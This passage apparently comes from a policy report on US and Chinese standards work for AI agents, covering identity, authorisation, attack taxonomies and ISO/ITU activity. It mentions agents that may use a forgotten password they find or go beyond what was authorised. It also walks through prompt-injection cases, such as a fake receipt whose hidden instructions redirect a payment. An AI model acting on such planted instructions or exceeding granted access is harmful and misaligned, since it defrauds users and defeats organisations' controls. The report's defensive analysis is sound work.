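The institutes could develop a method, which formal committees could then put to a wider vote. For example, the network's text could be balloted as a Publicly Available Specification, on which China and other countries outside the network could vote. The network would first need to finish a method for agents. After the Seoul meeting, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) named agents as a priority for its next guidance.

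## The United States and agent standards, 2025 and 2026

The American member of the testing network is supposed to help secure US dominance of international AI standards, in addition to its measurement work. The Biden administration created it inside NIST in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. President Trump's January 2025 order, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, made it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's global dominance in AI and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan.

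In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems and doing joint research on them. CAISI's tasks also included guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and working with the rest of NIST to ensure US dominance of international AI standards.

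The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025, and its passage on international bodies is largely about China. The plan said that many of these bodies, including the United Nations, the OECD and ITU, had backed burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It recommended that the State and Commerce departments use the US position in diplomatic and standards bodies to promote innovation and American values and to counter authoritarian influence. Under this recommendation, the US would stay in these bodies and argue its case there. A year later the administration stressed a different part of the plan. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the plan as a call to remove onerous regulations.

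Dominance is an odd goal for NIST, because the United States has only one vote in ISO, and a private organisation, ANSI, casts it. NIST can write drafts early, send good engineers to meetings and test whether a proposal works, but it cannot make other countries agree.

### A new name and much the same mandate

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the preferred federal term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). From October, NIST's documents called CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

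The centre's mandate hardly changed. Its page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes its main role in the same words as the June 2025 slides, with "SI" in place of "AI", and the task list still includes US dominance of international standards. Two of the six tasks mention standards, and none mentions agents. The other four cover voluntary agreements with companies, evaluations of American and foreign systems, searches for hidden malicious behaviour in "adversary" systems, and coordination with other agencies.

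The new term could still complicate standards work. Developers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people at almost everything, while the federal term covers software that people already use. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, a period that would have ended on 28 November. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that on 6 December some agencies still wrote "AI" and the definition was still causing confusion. If "SI" simply means AI, a committee that borrows an American text can change the term back. A narrower legal definition would be more awkward, because an agent might count as AI under ISO/IEC 22989 but fall outside the American guidance.

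### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched its initiative for agents on 17 February 2026. The launch notice, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, gave adoption as the main reason. If people doubted that agents were reliable, or if agents could not work with one another and with outside data, the market might fragment and fewer people might use them. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the initiative's three parts in more detail.

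To support industry-led standards, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines that companies can turn into standards. It also works with other agencies to bring more Americans into international bodies. This could matter because the firms in Büthe and Mattli's survey put a lot of weight on early involvement. NIST could alert companies to new proposals, though it has no power to settle their disagreements.

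For community protocols, NIST looks for barriers that keep agents from working together, and the National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source software, including agent protocols. The US government once supported TCP/IP in a similar way.

The research part covers how agents prove their identity to people and to other agents. NIST also intends to develop security evaluations that protocol designers and consumers can use. Consumers would gain the most, because they could compare two agents' results on the same test, which neither MCP nor A2A makes possible. NIST has recently evaluated models including China's DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but it does not seem to have published a comparison of agents for consumers.

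The launch notice and the initiative's page both cover security, trust and interoperability, but neither mentions safety. These topics overlap with safety only in part. For example, an agent that books the wrong flight when nobody is attacking it does not have a security fault.

### The request for information on security

In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for advice on agent security, with a deadline of 9 March. It asked about the threats that agents face, how to protect them, how to assess their security, how to limit and monitor the systems they work in, and anything else respondents thought relevant. The question about assessment bears most directly on a future test standard. The joint exercise of 2025 had shown how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of grader and tasks.

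Many of the published answers came from companies and groups that work on digital identity. The OpenID Foundation (2026) replied on 6 March through a group of its members who study threats to agents. They said that people and agents expect identity systems to offer detailed control over who may do what, but that the systems organisations have installed so far do not meet this expectation. For example, a company whose payroll software recognises only "administrator" and "employee" cannot give an agent permission only to correct one address.

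Two industry coalitions told NIST that organisations must be able to reconstruct events after an agent fails. According to Kotz's summary of their comments, *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, this requires durable logs that separate what a person intended from what the agent did. Such logs would help a court or an insurer assign responsibility, which identity checks alone cannot do.

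CAISI planned listening sessions, starting in April, on barriers to using AI in particular sectors, with a focus on agents. NIST has since published more on agent identity and attacks, but by early December it had apparently not issued a finished guideline based on the responses to the request.

### The identity and authorisation project

Another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), builds working examples of secure systems from commercial products. On 5 February 2026 it proposed doing this for agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to identify agents and verify their identity, limit and delegate authority, keep records that nobody can alter or deny, and prevent planted instructions or reduce the damage they do.

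Some of the questions Booth and colleagues asked have no settled answer. Security engineers follow a rule called least privilege, which means giving software only the access it needs. Booth and colleagues asked how to apply this rule to an agent when nobody can fully predict what access it will need. They also asked what should happen when an agent combines data from several sources. An employee may be allowed to see executives' travel bookings and, separately, a list of companies that the finance department is studying. An agent that puts the two together could reveal a planned takeover.

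The proposal covers agents inside companies and agencies, with office work, security monitoring and software development as its examples. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, though a later phase might include them. The airline in the flight demonstration would therefore get little help, because it faces a buyer it does not know. The limit makes the project easier to finish, since an employer controls both the agent and the systems it uses, but it excludes the harder problem, which affects consumers.

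Booth and colleagues proposed to build on existing standards and protocols, including OAuth, OpenID Connect, MCP and three less familiar ones. SPIFFE gives a running program a cryptographic identity. SCIM creates, updates and removes accounts across many systems, so a company could use it to withdraw a retired agent's access everywhere. Next Generation Access Control represents users, data and permissions as a connected graph and can change permissions in response to an event, such as the end of a project.

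*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the NCCoE received more than 600 formal responses. In one, the digital identity company Spruce Systems (2026) wanted agents to authenticate cryptographically and suggested adapting the assurance levels that NIST already sets for people. Those levels run from one to three, and the highest requires a hardware device. Similar levels for agents would give a service a simple measure of how sure it can be about which agent is calling.

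The two posts that followed came from the same NIST team. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, on 27 August, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo drew on the responses to describe five bad habits:

- People give agents their own passwords, so nobody can tell afterwards who acted.
- Developers give agents keys that last for months and work for anyone who copies them.
- Companies give agents far wider access than a task needs.
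- Users run agents on their own computers under their own accounts.
- Designers rely too much on a person to approve each step.

Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledged that none of this is specific to AI, but agents make it worse because they work fast and try many routes to a goal. For example, an agent that finds a forgotten password in a file may use it.

Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, written with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy, turned to design principles on 27 October.

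The demonstration had not begun by the autumn. Galluzzo's summary of a talk scheduled for 10 November still called it "planned", nine months after the proposal. The proposal's possible next steps included a draft project description and a call for companies to take part. The practice guide would come later and describe a working system and the lessons from building it.

### One delegated action

The standards NIST names could work together when, for example, an employee asks the company's agent to claim back $640 for an airline ticket.

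1. The company's SPIFFE system checks where the agent's software is running and gives it a short-lived cryptographic identity. The agent now has credentials of its own and does not need the employee's password.
2. The employee logs in through OpenID Connect, which tells the company's systems who is making the request.
3. The agent asks an OAuth authorisation server for permission. With ordinary OAuth it might ask for a broad right to file expenses. With an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, it can ask to file one claim, for $640, payable to this employee.
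4. The server checks company policy and may ask the employee to approve. It then issues a token that lasts a few minutes, works only at the expenses service, and can name both the employee and the agent.
5. The agent sends the claim with the token. Under an extension called DPoP, it also signs each request with a private key, and the expenses service checks the signature against the key tied to the token. A thief who copied the token but not the key could not use it.
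6. The expenses service asks the payroll system to pay. Transaction Tokens, which the IETF is still developing, would carry the details of the original request along, so that payroll can see that the authority covers one payment of $640.
7. Each system records the employee, the agent and the action.

Short-lived tokens help a great deal if one leaks, because a stolen key that lasts a year can be used for about 100,000 times as long as a token that lasts five minutes. The limits on amount and payee also help if the agent goes wrong after it gets the token.

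They help less if something misleads the agent earlier. Suppose a fake receipt contains hidden instructions to send the money to another bank account. If the agent reads the receipt before step 3, it may put the attacker's account into its request. A policy that allows payment only to the employee's registered account would stop the fraud. Without such a policy, the employee's approval would be the only protection left, because the token and signature would be valid and the logs would be accurate.

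People are unreliable at reviewing frequent approval requests. Fisher and Galluzzo compared such requests to an attack in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one. They noted that some suppliers are working on "flight plans", in which a person approves a series of actions in advance. This reduces interruptions, but the person has to judge the plan before the agent has read the documents that might mislead it.

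Longer chains are harder still. WorkOS pointed out that NIST's proposal leaves open the case where one agent starts another, which then calls a third. One reader commenting on the August post said that the work may drift away from what the person authorised even when every identity is known and every permission is valid. Another objected that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. Both comments are fair, though the first describes a gap in the standards and the second a limit that no identity standard could remove.

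A shop or airline may not be able to tell a consumer's agent from the consumer, particularly if the consumer has shared a password. Fisher and Galluzzo said FIDO's work on credentials that tie an agent to a person was still in its early phases. The government has similar trouble with its own agents. In August, Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

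### Control overlays and the taxonomy of attacks

NIST's control overlays may have more force than the identity project. They adapt SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must use for their information systems. An overlay is a selection of those controls for one kind of system, with guidance on how to apply them. For example, the catalogue's control on least privilege limits access to what assigned tasks require. An overlay for agents could apply this limit to each tool an agent can call, and require the organisation to review the list of tools whenever somebody adds one.

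NIST proposed overlays for AI in August 2025. Two of the five planned uses are single-agent and multi-agent systems, according to the consultancy IDMWORKS. NIST was still developing the overlays in 2026. Once they are final, agencies could require suppliers to follow them, as they do with the government's encryption standard.

On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with a focus on agents. The previous edition, from March 2025, covered AI more broadly. The draft sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage in the system's life, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge (NIST, 2026). It also lists ways to reduce the attacks and includes a glossary and a separate index of attacks on agents. Comments close on 18 December.

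The fake receipt shows how such a classification works. The attack happens after the company deploys the agent. The attacker wants to change what the agent does, can supply a document but cannot alter the model, and does not need to know how the model works. Poisoning the model's training data would fall into a different category, because it happens earlier and requires more access. A company that defends only against poisoned training data would still pay the fake claim.

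A taxonomy defines terms, so nobody can pass or fail it. It mainly helps laboratories describe an attack in the same way before they compare results. NIST wants it to provide a common language for later standards, so the term "Agentic SI Systems" is a poor choice for readers abroad.

CAISI also published general practices in October for preparing for and responding to incidents while companies train and evaluate models. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticised NIST's guidance for leaving victims exposed.

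### How fast the work has moved

| Date | Output | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Proposal for control overlays, including two for agents | Overlays in development |
| January 2026 | Request for information on agent security | Request, closed 9 March |
| 5 February 2026 | Concept paper on agent identity and authorisation | Draft, comments closed 2 April |
| 17 February 2026 | AI Agent Standards Initiative | Programme, under way |
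| From April 2026 | Listening sessions on barriers to adoption | Consultation |
| 27 August 2026 | Post on identity and bad habits | Informal advice |
| October 2026 | Incident-readiness practices | Guidance |
| 27 October 2026 | Post on design principles for agent identity | Informal advice |
| 9 November 2026 | Taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems | Draft, comments open to 18 December |
| By early December 2026 | SP 2400-801, on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do | Draft, comments open to 22 February 2027 |
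| No date set | Demonstration of agent identity | Planned |

None of these is a standard. Neither the incident practices nor the last draft in the table, which appears among NIST's recent notices, is specifically about agents.

NIST started quickly. Three months after Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation, two consultations on agents were open or had just closed. After that, NIST worked at an ordinary pace. In the nine and a half months from the launch of the initiative to early December, it produced drafts, posts and one piece of more general guidance. Over the same period, the length of task that agents can complete would have grown by a factor of 2.6 to 4.7, depending on which of METR's two growth rates is used.

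NIST finished the AI Risk Management Framework 18 months after its first request for information in July 2021. A guideline on agent security that took as long would appear in July 2027, which would be quicker than most International Standards. Some of the delay is useful, because NIST needs time to read more than 600 responses and a failed laboratory demonstration can keep companies from adopting a bad design. But the guideline would still have to go through a standards body to become a formal standard.

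### The case for voluntary work, and the criticism

The main argument for leaving industry in the lead is that the engineers who see agents fail in use work for the companies that run them. A government that wrote its own protocol could repeat the mistake of OSI. NIST avoids some of that risk by starting from OAuth and other standards that companies already use. Voluntary guidelines are also easier to correct than laws, and nobody has to follow a guideline that turns out to be wrong.

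Voluntary standards can gain force later through government purchasing. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support evaluation of AI when agencies buy it through USAi, a shared service.

The main objection is that companies will standardise what helps them sell. Identity and interoperability standards open markets, because a bank or an airline will not let agents in without them. A published failure rate could drive away a supplier's customers, so industry has less reason to write a standard for measuring one. The American programme's record so far fits this objection. NIST has put most of its detailed work on agents into identity, access and attacks, and has not proposed a limit on how often an agent may make a costly mistake. Such a limit would need a sound test, which is a reason to put test methods first.

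Guidance also does little to stop people from taking insecure shortcuts when they are in a hurry. A commenter on NIST's August post, who works on a competing design, wrote that people adopt each of the bad habits because it is the quickest way to get an agent working, and that advice will not stop them. Fisher and Galluzzo had similarly argued that the secure method must also be the easy one for consumers. Suppliers could make it easy by changing their products' default settings, but a voluntary programme cannot require them to.

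The administration has accepted a stronger role where it fears cyberattacks. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported in June that a new order told agencies to expand their oversight of advanced AI systems and asked for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The order deals with the models themselves, so it would not help a buyer judge whether an agent built on one of them handles payments correctly.

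Staff and money limit what NIST can do. In June 2025 it had an acting director and an acting head of its Standards Coordination Office. Congress had let NIST spend up to $10 million on the Safety Institute in 2024, when the British institute had about £66 million a year. In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting NIST's budget by $325 million, but Congress did not adopt the cut. The notice launching the agent initiative specified no budget or staff numbers. CAISI also has to test American and foreign models, work with the defence and intelligence agencies, and argue against foreign regulation.

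Those duties may also conflict. A laboratory that wants other countries to accept its test methods benefits from looking neutral, but CAISI's official tasks include both judging "adversary" systems and securing American dominance. Its methods could still be sound, and other countries can check them if NIST publishes enough detail. But a delegate from a third country choosing between an American and a Chinese draft would have reason to ask whether either was designed to favour its own country's products.

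## China's national standards for agents, 2024 to 2026

China published national documents on agent identity while NIST was still planning its demonstration. The work grew out of a programme that Chinese ministries set out in a 2024 guide to AI standards, translated into English by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministries aimed for at least 50 new national and industry standards by 2026. They also wanted more than 1,000 companies to promote and apply standards, and Chinese experts to help write at least 20 international ones.

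The ministries probably met the first target easily. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) put the total at nearly 200 in August, though this running total may include standards older than the guide. *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (祝, 2026) reported in July that 146 national AI standards projects were under way. Such a target also rewards ministries for splitting a subject into several documents. Official announcements count the seven-part series on agents as seven national standards.

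### The May 2026 policy on agents

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry and the state planning commission issued China's first policy on agents. The policy defines agents as systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. This definition excludes a simple thermostat, which has no memory. Unlike ITU's definition, it does not require an agent to act on anyone's behalf.

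The policy's word for agent, *zhinengti* ("intelligent entity"), has the same emphasis. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) noted that Chinese writers also use terms built on *daili* ("representative" or "proxy"). A committee working from the official definition could write a complete set of rules for agents without asking whom each agent represents.

The policy calls for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. For a traveller, these might be whether to make the trip, whether to pay for a ticket and which fares to compare, respectively. The policy does not assign specific actions to these levels, so a travel company would still have to work out where a $30 seat upgrade belongs. Users must also keep the final say over what the agent does autonomously. That is easy to arrange for a draft email but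 hard for a non-refundable ticket if the traveller learns of the purchase only afterwards.

In sensitive sectors, regulators could require companies to file details of their agents, have them tested and recall faulty ones. For entertainment and office work, regulators would rely more on companies' own assessments and the rules of online platforms.

The policy also lists many standards to write, including ones on data exchange, quality evaluation, security and certification. It supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, and directs officials to promote the Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP), a Chinese protocol for connecting agents. It proposes platforms where companies would register agents and declare what the agents can do, and where others could look up an agent's developer and any certificates. Its only statement on international standards is that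 China should participate actively.

Geopolitechs summed up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It reported that many Chinese experts think limits on computing power, credit and access, together with a way to shut agents down, can prevent the loss of control that worries many Americans. If they are right, standards for identity and permissions would provide much of the protection needed, although an agent could still pay the wrong person while staying within its credit limit.

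### The seven documents

Work on the agent standards began before the policy. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and more than 80 other organisations launched an initiative on agent protocols, according to 科技日报's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026). In December, a first group of 27 organisations, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom, began piloting the protocol. A catalogue entry, *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026), dates the second part of the series to 22 May 2026, and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) presented the whole series on 26 June.

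The series therefore took about ten months from initiative to publication. At the rates METR measured, the length of tasks agents can complete would have grown three- to fivefold in that period.

Reports disagree about the number of documents and drafting organisations. 科技日报 counted eight documents and more than 30 organisations. 周 (2026), in *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新*, reported seven documents, more than 70 organisations and over 100 experts. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) also gives the number of parts as seven and describes them.

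| Part | Subject | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General architecture | The overall structure and the role of each participant |
| 2 | Identity code | How to encode, assign and manage the codes |
| 3 | Identity management | Registration, accounts, credentials and authentication |
| 4 | Agent description | The description of an agent's abilities, and how to register, release and change it |
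| 5 | Discovery | The process for finding a suitable agent |
| 6 | Interaction | Exchanges between two agents, within a group, or a mixture |
| 7 | Tool invocation | The structure, steps and data formats for calling outside tools |

The architecture divides the participants into five domains:

- The user domain starts tasks and receives the results.
- The agent domain contains the agents, which keep their identities and descriptions up to date, deal with one another and call tools.
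- The management service domain issues identities and credentials and handles authentication.
- The interconnection service domain manages the descriptions, helps agents find one another and passes on their messages.
- The resource access domain supplies tools and other outside resources, such as an airline's fare database.

Separate domains make the system easier to change. In principle, a better search service could replace the old one without anyone having to reissue the agents' identities.

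### One agent from registration to revocation

Suppose a Chinese travel company wants phone assistants to use its flight-booking agent. Under the series, the agent would go through eight steps:

1. **Registration.** The company applies to a registration service for an identity.
2. **Verification.** The service checks the application. The ministry does not explain what this involves, so the service might check little more than who the company is.
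3. **Identity code.** The service opens an account for the agent and assigns it a code. The code has several levels, much as a telephone number contains a country code and an area code, and belongs to one agent only.
4. **Credentials.** The service issues credentials that let the agent prove the code is its own. Without them, an impostor could simply copy the code.
5. **Discovery.** The company registers a description of what the agent can do. When a traveller asks a phone assistant for a flight, the assistant searches the descriptions and finds the agent.
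6. **Mutual authentication.** The assistant and the booking agent check each other's identity before they exchange anything else. The booking agent can then decide what the assistant may ask it to do.
7. **Tool call.** The booking agent searches the airline's fare database, using the data format in Part 7, and returns the results to the assistant.
8. **Revocation.** If the company withdraws the agent, the registration service can cancel its identity. It can also lock an identity temporarily and unlock it later, according to the ministry's Chinese text in 工信微报's *AI进入“协同时代”！《人工智能 智能体互联》系列国家标准解读* (2026).

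How well a lock works would depend on how agents check credentials. If they query the registration service every time, a lock takes effect at once, but the service's operator can see which agents deal with one another. If they check a digital signature themselves, the operator sees less, but a locked agent may keep working until its credentials expire. With either method, a lock does not shut down the agent's software. If the agent had already sent a payment order when the lock took effect, the bank would have to stop the payment.

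### What the series leaves to others

The ministry's summary lists no rules for how well an agent must behave, such as a maximum error rate, a test of how it responds to planted instructions or a list of actions that need a person's approval. An identity code mainly helps users find out who is responsible for an agent, although the ministry said they would be able to find out whether the agent can be trusted.

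祝 quoted Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of the institute that led the drafting, as saying that the series sets basic principles and thresholds for agents' capabilities. The ministry's description of the seven parts does not support the claim about thresholds. Part 4 covers how to describe an agent's abilities, which is different from setting a minimum level for them.

The rule of one code per agent could also cause problems for, say, a travel company that runs thousands of copies of the same software at once and replaces the underlying model twice a year. If all the copies share a code, a log that records only the code is not enough to identify the copy that made a mistake. If the code stays the same when the model changes, other agents may trust a system that now behaves differently. A service can update an agent's identity information, but the ministry does not say which changes should require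 a new check.

There is also a gap in how agents pass on a user's authority. Mutual authentication lets each agent in a chain know its immediate neighbour, but the ministry describes no way to tell the airline at the end which traveller made the request or how much they agreed to spend. Liu Xiangang, another vice-president of the institute, told the July meeting reported by 周 that standards for auditing agents and for agents' transactions were still missing. Those standards might fill part of this gap.

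A separate standard will deal with security. On 27 June SAC approved 29 projects for mandatory standards, mostly for machines. One is "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application" (国家标准委, 2026). SAC allowed 18 months for it, until late December 2027. The Cyberspace Administration is in charge, and SAC named China Mobile, the electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency centre as drafters.

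The Chinese title uses *anquan*, which can mean safety or security. The standard might therefore cover ordinary mistakes as well as attacks, although the official English title uses "security", which suggests a narrower scope. Eighteen months would be half the time ISO and IEC normally allow before the approval stage.

### Why SAC published guidance first

The prefix of a Chinese standard's number shows its status. GB marks a mandatory national standard, GB/T a recommended one, and GB/Z a guiding technical document, which has the least force. No company has to follow GB/Z 185 unless a law, regulator or contract requires it. In this respect it is more like NIST's guidelines than Europe's harmonised standards.

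SAC described its choice as "agile standardisation", according to *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* by SESEC, which represents the European standards bodies in China. In a new field, SAC publishes guidance first so that companies can quickly agree on an approach and learn early what regulators may expect. It wants standards to lead innovation rather than trail industry.

The immaturity of the technology also supports a cautious start. Wang Zhiqin, a vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an institute under the industry ministry, said in July that networks of agents were still at an early, exploratory stage. At the same conference Han Xia, who helps run an advisory committee at the ministry, listed unclear architecture and competing identifier protocols among the unsolved problems. SAC could correct mistakes more easily in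 guidance than in a mandatory code that every company had already built into its products.

A supplier that expects the identity code to become compulsory has a reason to adopt it while it is still guidance, particularly if it sells to the Chinese government. 赵 (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*, reported another official argument for adoption, that companies could reuse standard components and bring products to market sooner. The reports give no estimate of the savings.

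### The pilots and a possible mandate

SAC intends to make the identity-code standards mandatory after organisations have tested them and reported their experience, but it has not announced a date. By 23 July registries had issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in important industries (第一财经, *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*, 2026). At the same meeting organisers handed out the first "nodes" for the codes, which suggests that several organisations will run parts of the system.

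The published evidence from the pilots is limited. Inspur, a software company that helped write the series, told 科技日报 that it had confirmed the documents were workable and effective in real business use. It gave no figures on failed authentications, delays, fraud or cost, and it had an interest in the result. Two thousand agents may be enough to find faults in the registration process, but the system would have to work for far more if every agent in China needed a code. A useful pilot would also attempt to steal credentials and measure how long a lock takes to reach every other agent.

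The effect on foreign companies would depend on how widely the mandate applied. SESEC warned that all agents operating in China might soon need a Chinese identifier. For example, if phone assistants in China had to authenticate every agent they dealt with, a European airline's ticket-selling agent would need an identifier before it could quote a fare to a Chinese traveller.

Adding the protocol might be easier than registering the agent. The airline could support AIP in China and A2A elsewhere, much as phone makers once built both WAPI and Wi-Fi into one handset. To register, though, it might have to give a Chinese registry details of the agent's developer and how it deploys the agent, and the registry could lock the agent and halt sales. A foreign company would want to know the grounds for a lock and how to appeal.

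The WTO duty to follow international standards would offer limited protection. Zhu Meina, a SAC official, pointed out that there is no international consensus on agent identity yet, so China would have little to depart from. The duty also does not cover services, so it would apply more clearly to a phone sold with a built-in agent than to an airline's online booking agent.

### AIP beside MCP and A2A

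In its only sentence on the foreign protocols MCP and A2A, the industry ministry says they have not produced a consensus and do not fully meet the industry's needs, but it does not specify those needs. The Chinese standards differ most clearly from these protocols on identity and registration.

| | Chinese series and AIP | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | One code for each agent, from a registration service | Optional token; requests name the client software | Agent card, with an optional signature |
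| Registration | Before the agent receives a code | No common identity register | No standard registry |
| Check before interaction | Each agent authenticates the other | Depends on whether the server requires authorisation | Depends on the credentials the card asks for |
| Control over access | Rules based on identity and authentication | Permissions defined by each server | Each agent's own policy |
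| Way to stop an agent | A registration service can lock or cancel its identity | A person should be able to refuse a tool call | The client can ask to cancel a task |
| Status | National guidance, with a plan to make the code mandatory | Industry specification | Industry specification |

Registration lets an airline check an unfamiliar agent's code against a common system, whereas an A2A card may come from a company the airline has never heard of. After a fraud, the police or a bank could use the code to find the company that registered the agent. Registration also makes it possible to exclude an agent from many services at once, which neither MCP nor A2A can do by itself.

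The drawback is that agents would depend on a central registration service. If it failed or an attacker broke into it, many unrelated companies could be affected. A small developer who can now publish an A2A card in an afternoon might have to wait for a check. The registry's operator, or a government that controls it, could also block an agent for reasons other than safety. Private platforms have similar power over the apps in their stores, but a developer can sometimes use a different store.

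AIP could be used alongside the foreign protocols. A company could use the Chinese identity code and still connect its agent to tools through MCP, if software translated between the two. Huawei helped write the Chinese series, and its phone assistant uses A2A. A translation layer would probably cost Huawei less than giving up either market.

### China in the international bodies

China took part in international work on agents before it published its own series. In the first half of 2025, ITU approved F.748.46, a recommendation (ITU's term for a standard) on requirements and evaluation methods for agents built on large models. It covers how well an agent perceives its surroundings, plans, carries out tasks and works with other agents. According to DigiChina, Chinese state media reported that CAICT had led the work.

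F.748.46 therefore covers something the GB/Z series leaves out, but it mainly addresses capability. A planning test could show that an agent finds the cheapest route to Seoul without showing whether it would obey a malicious instruction hidden on a hotel's website, a risk the government institutes tested in their joint exercise. Better planning could make such an attack more damaging, because the agent would carry out the attacker's instructions more competently.

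China's wider role is harder to measure. In November 2026 its market regulator announced that China was leading the development of 78 international AI standards. 王 (2026), in *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*, reported for Xinhua that 29 deal with general subjects such as data governance, human-machine interaction and trustworthiness. The other 49 cover uses such as smart cities, manufacturing, logistics and water supply.

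The figure of 78 covers ISO and IEC standards whose development China leads, some of which may not be published yet. It excludes ITU, where CAICT led the recommendation on agents. The regulator did not publish a matching count for other countries, so the figure does not show China's share of the total. SC 42 had 92 standards published or in development in July. If all 29 general standards belonged to SC 42, China would lead just under a third of its work, but the regulator did not say that they do. The 49 sector standards involve 15 technical organisations and probably include work for many other committees.

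Leading a project gives a country influence over the first draft and the handling of comments, but no extra votes. Counting projects also gives a vocabulary for smart water meters the same weight as a method for testing agents.

Chinese officials also claimed that the EU has adopted a Chinese-led standard on data quality as an important basis for assessing AI compliance (林, 2026, *我国已牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*). This seems overstated if it refers to the AI Act, because the main European standard on datasets was still in development in the autumn. European experts may well have used the Chinese-led text in their drafting, which would be real influence but would carry less legal weight than adoption.

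The same report described an international guide to the risks of generative AI that China is writing with other countries. The guide covers deepfakes and poisoned models, which are models an attacker has corrupted. This is closer to safety than most of China's work on agents, though risk guidance does not set a failure rate.

China is also promoting its agent series outside formal ballots. It released an English translation at the 2026 World AI Conference, plans Russian and Arabic versions, and intends to promote the series with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. If companies in those countries adopt the identity code, their governments would have a practical reason to support it in a later vote. 802.11i benefited in much the same way from equipment already in use.

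The World AI Cooperation Organization could give China another way to promote its standards abroad. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, and the Chinese government said the body would help countries align their AI rules and technical standards. It could encourage member governments to use the Chinese standards without waiting for ISO, but its endorsement alone would not make them international standards under the WTO's principles.

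### Officials' reasons and foreign concerns

Chinese officials give practical reasons for setting national standards early. SESEC reported that Zhu wanted to connect agents that cannot work together, make them easier to trace and reduce the cost of innovation. Companies elsewhere have the same problems, and the OpenID Foundation and NIST have described similar gaps in agent identity. Sun Wei, a deputy director at the market regulator, also told reporters in November that China's experience with AI could supply standards for the rest of the world.

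European concerns are mainly about trade. SESEC thinks China is highly likely to develop its protocols at home and then propose them to ISO, IEC and ITU, and it advised European companies to watch for such proposals. That route is legitimate, and European bodies also send their work to ISO. Foreign companies that sell high-risk AI in Europe must likewise comply with the AI Act, but they can do so without using a harmonised standard, whereas a mandatory Chinese code might leave them no alternative.

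The complaint in the US AI Action Plan about Chinese influence on surveillance standards predates the series. An identity code that lets authorities trace an agent could revive it, particularly if registries also recorded whom each agent dealt with. Traceability is also among the aims of NIST's project on agent identity. In NIST's examples, however, an employer keeps the records and can withdraw an agent's access to the employer's systems, whereas locking a national identity could cut the agent off from every service that relies on the code.

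Foreign companies may have a chance to influence the mandatory security standard before it is final. In the notice approving the project, the Standardization Administration of China (国家标准委) told drafters to consult widely and planned an English version. It would help companies comply, but if it appeared only after the consultation closed, it would be too late to help them influence the text.

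## The ITU, ISO and IEC take up agents, 2025 and 2026

The United States and China both take part in ISO, IEC and ITU, which makes these bodies an obvious place to look for standards both countries could accept. The three organisations held the International AI Standards Summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025 and issued a joint text, the Seoul Statement, on the first day. ISO expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries, according to its *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reports that about 270 came, from 49 countries.

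In the statement, ISO, IEC and ITU promised to consider the social context of AI when they write standards, to study how standards and human rights affect each other, to bring a wider range of people into the work, and to help the public and private sectors build AI skills. The statement sets no deadlines, lists no standards to write, and does not mention agents.

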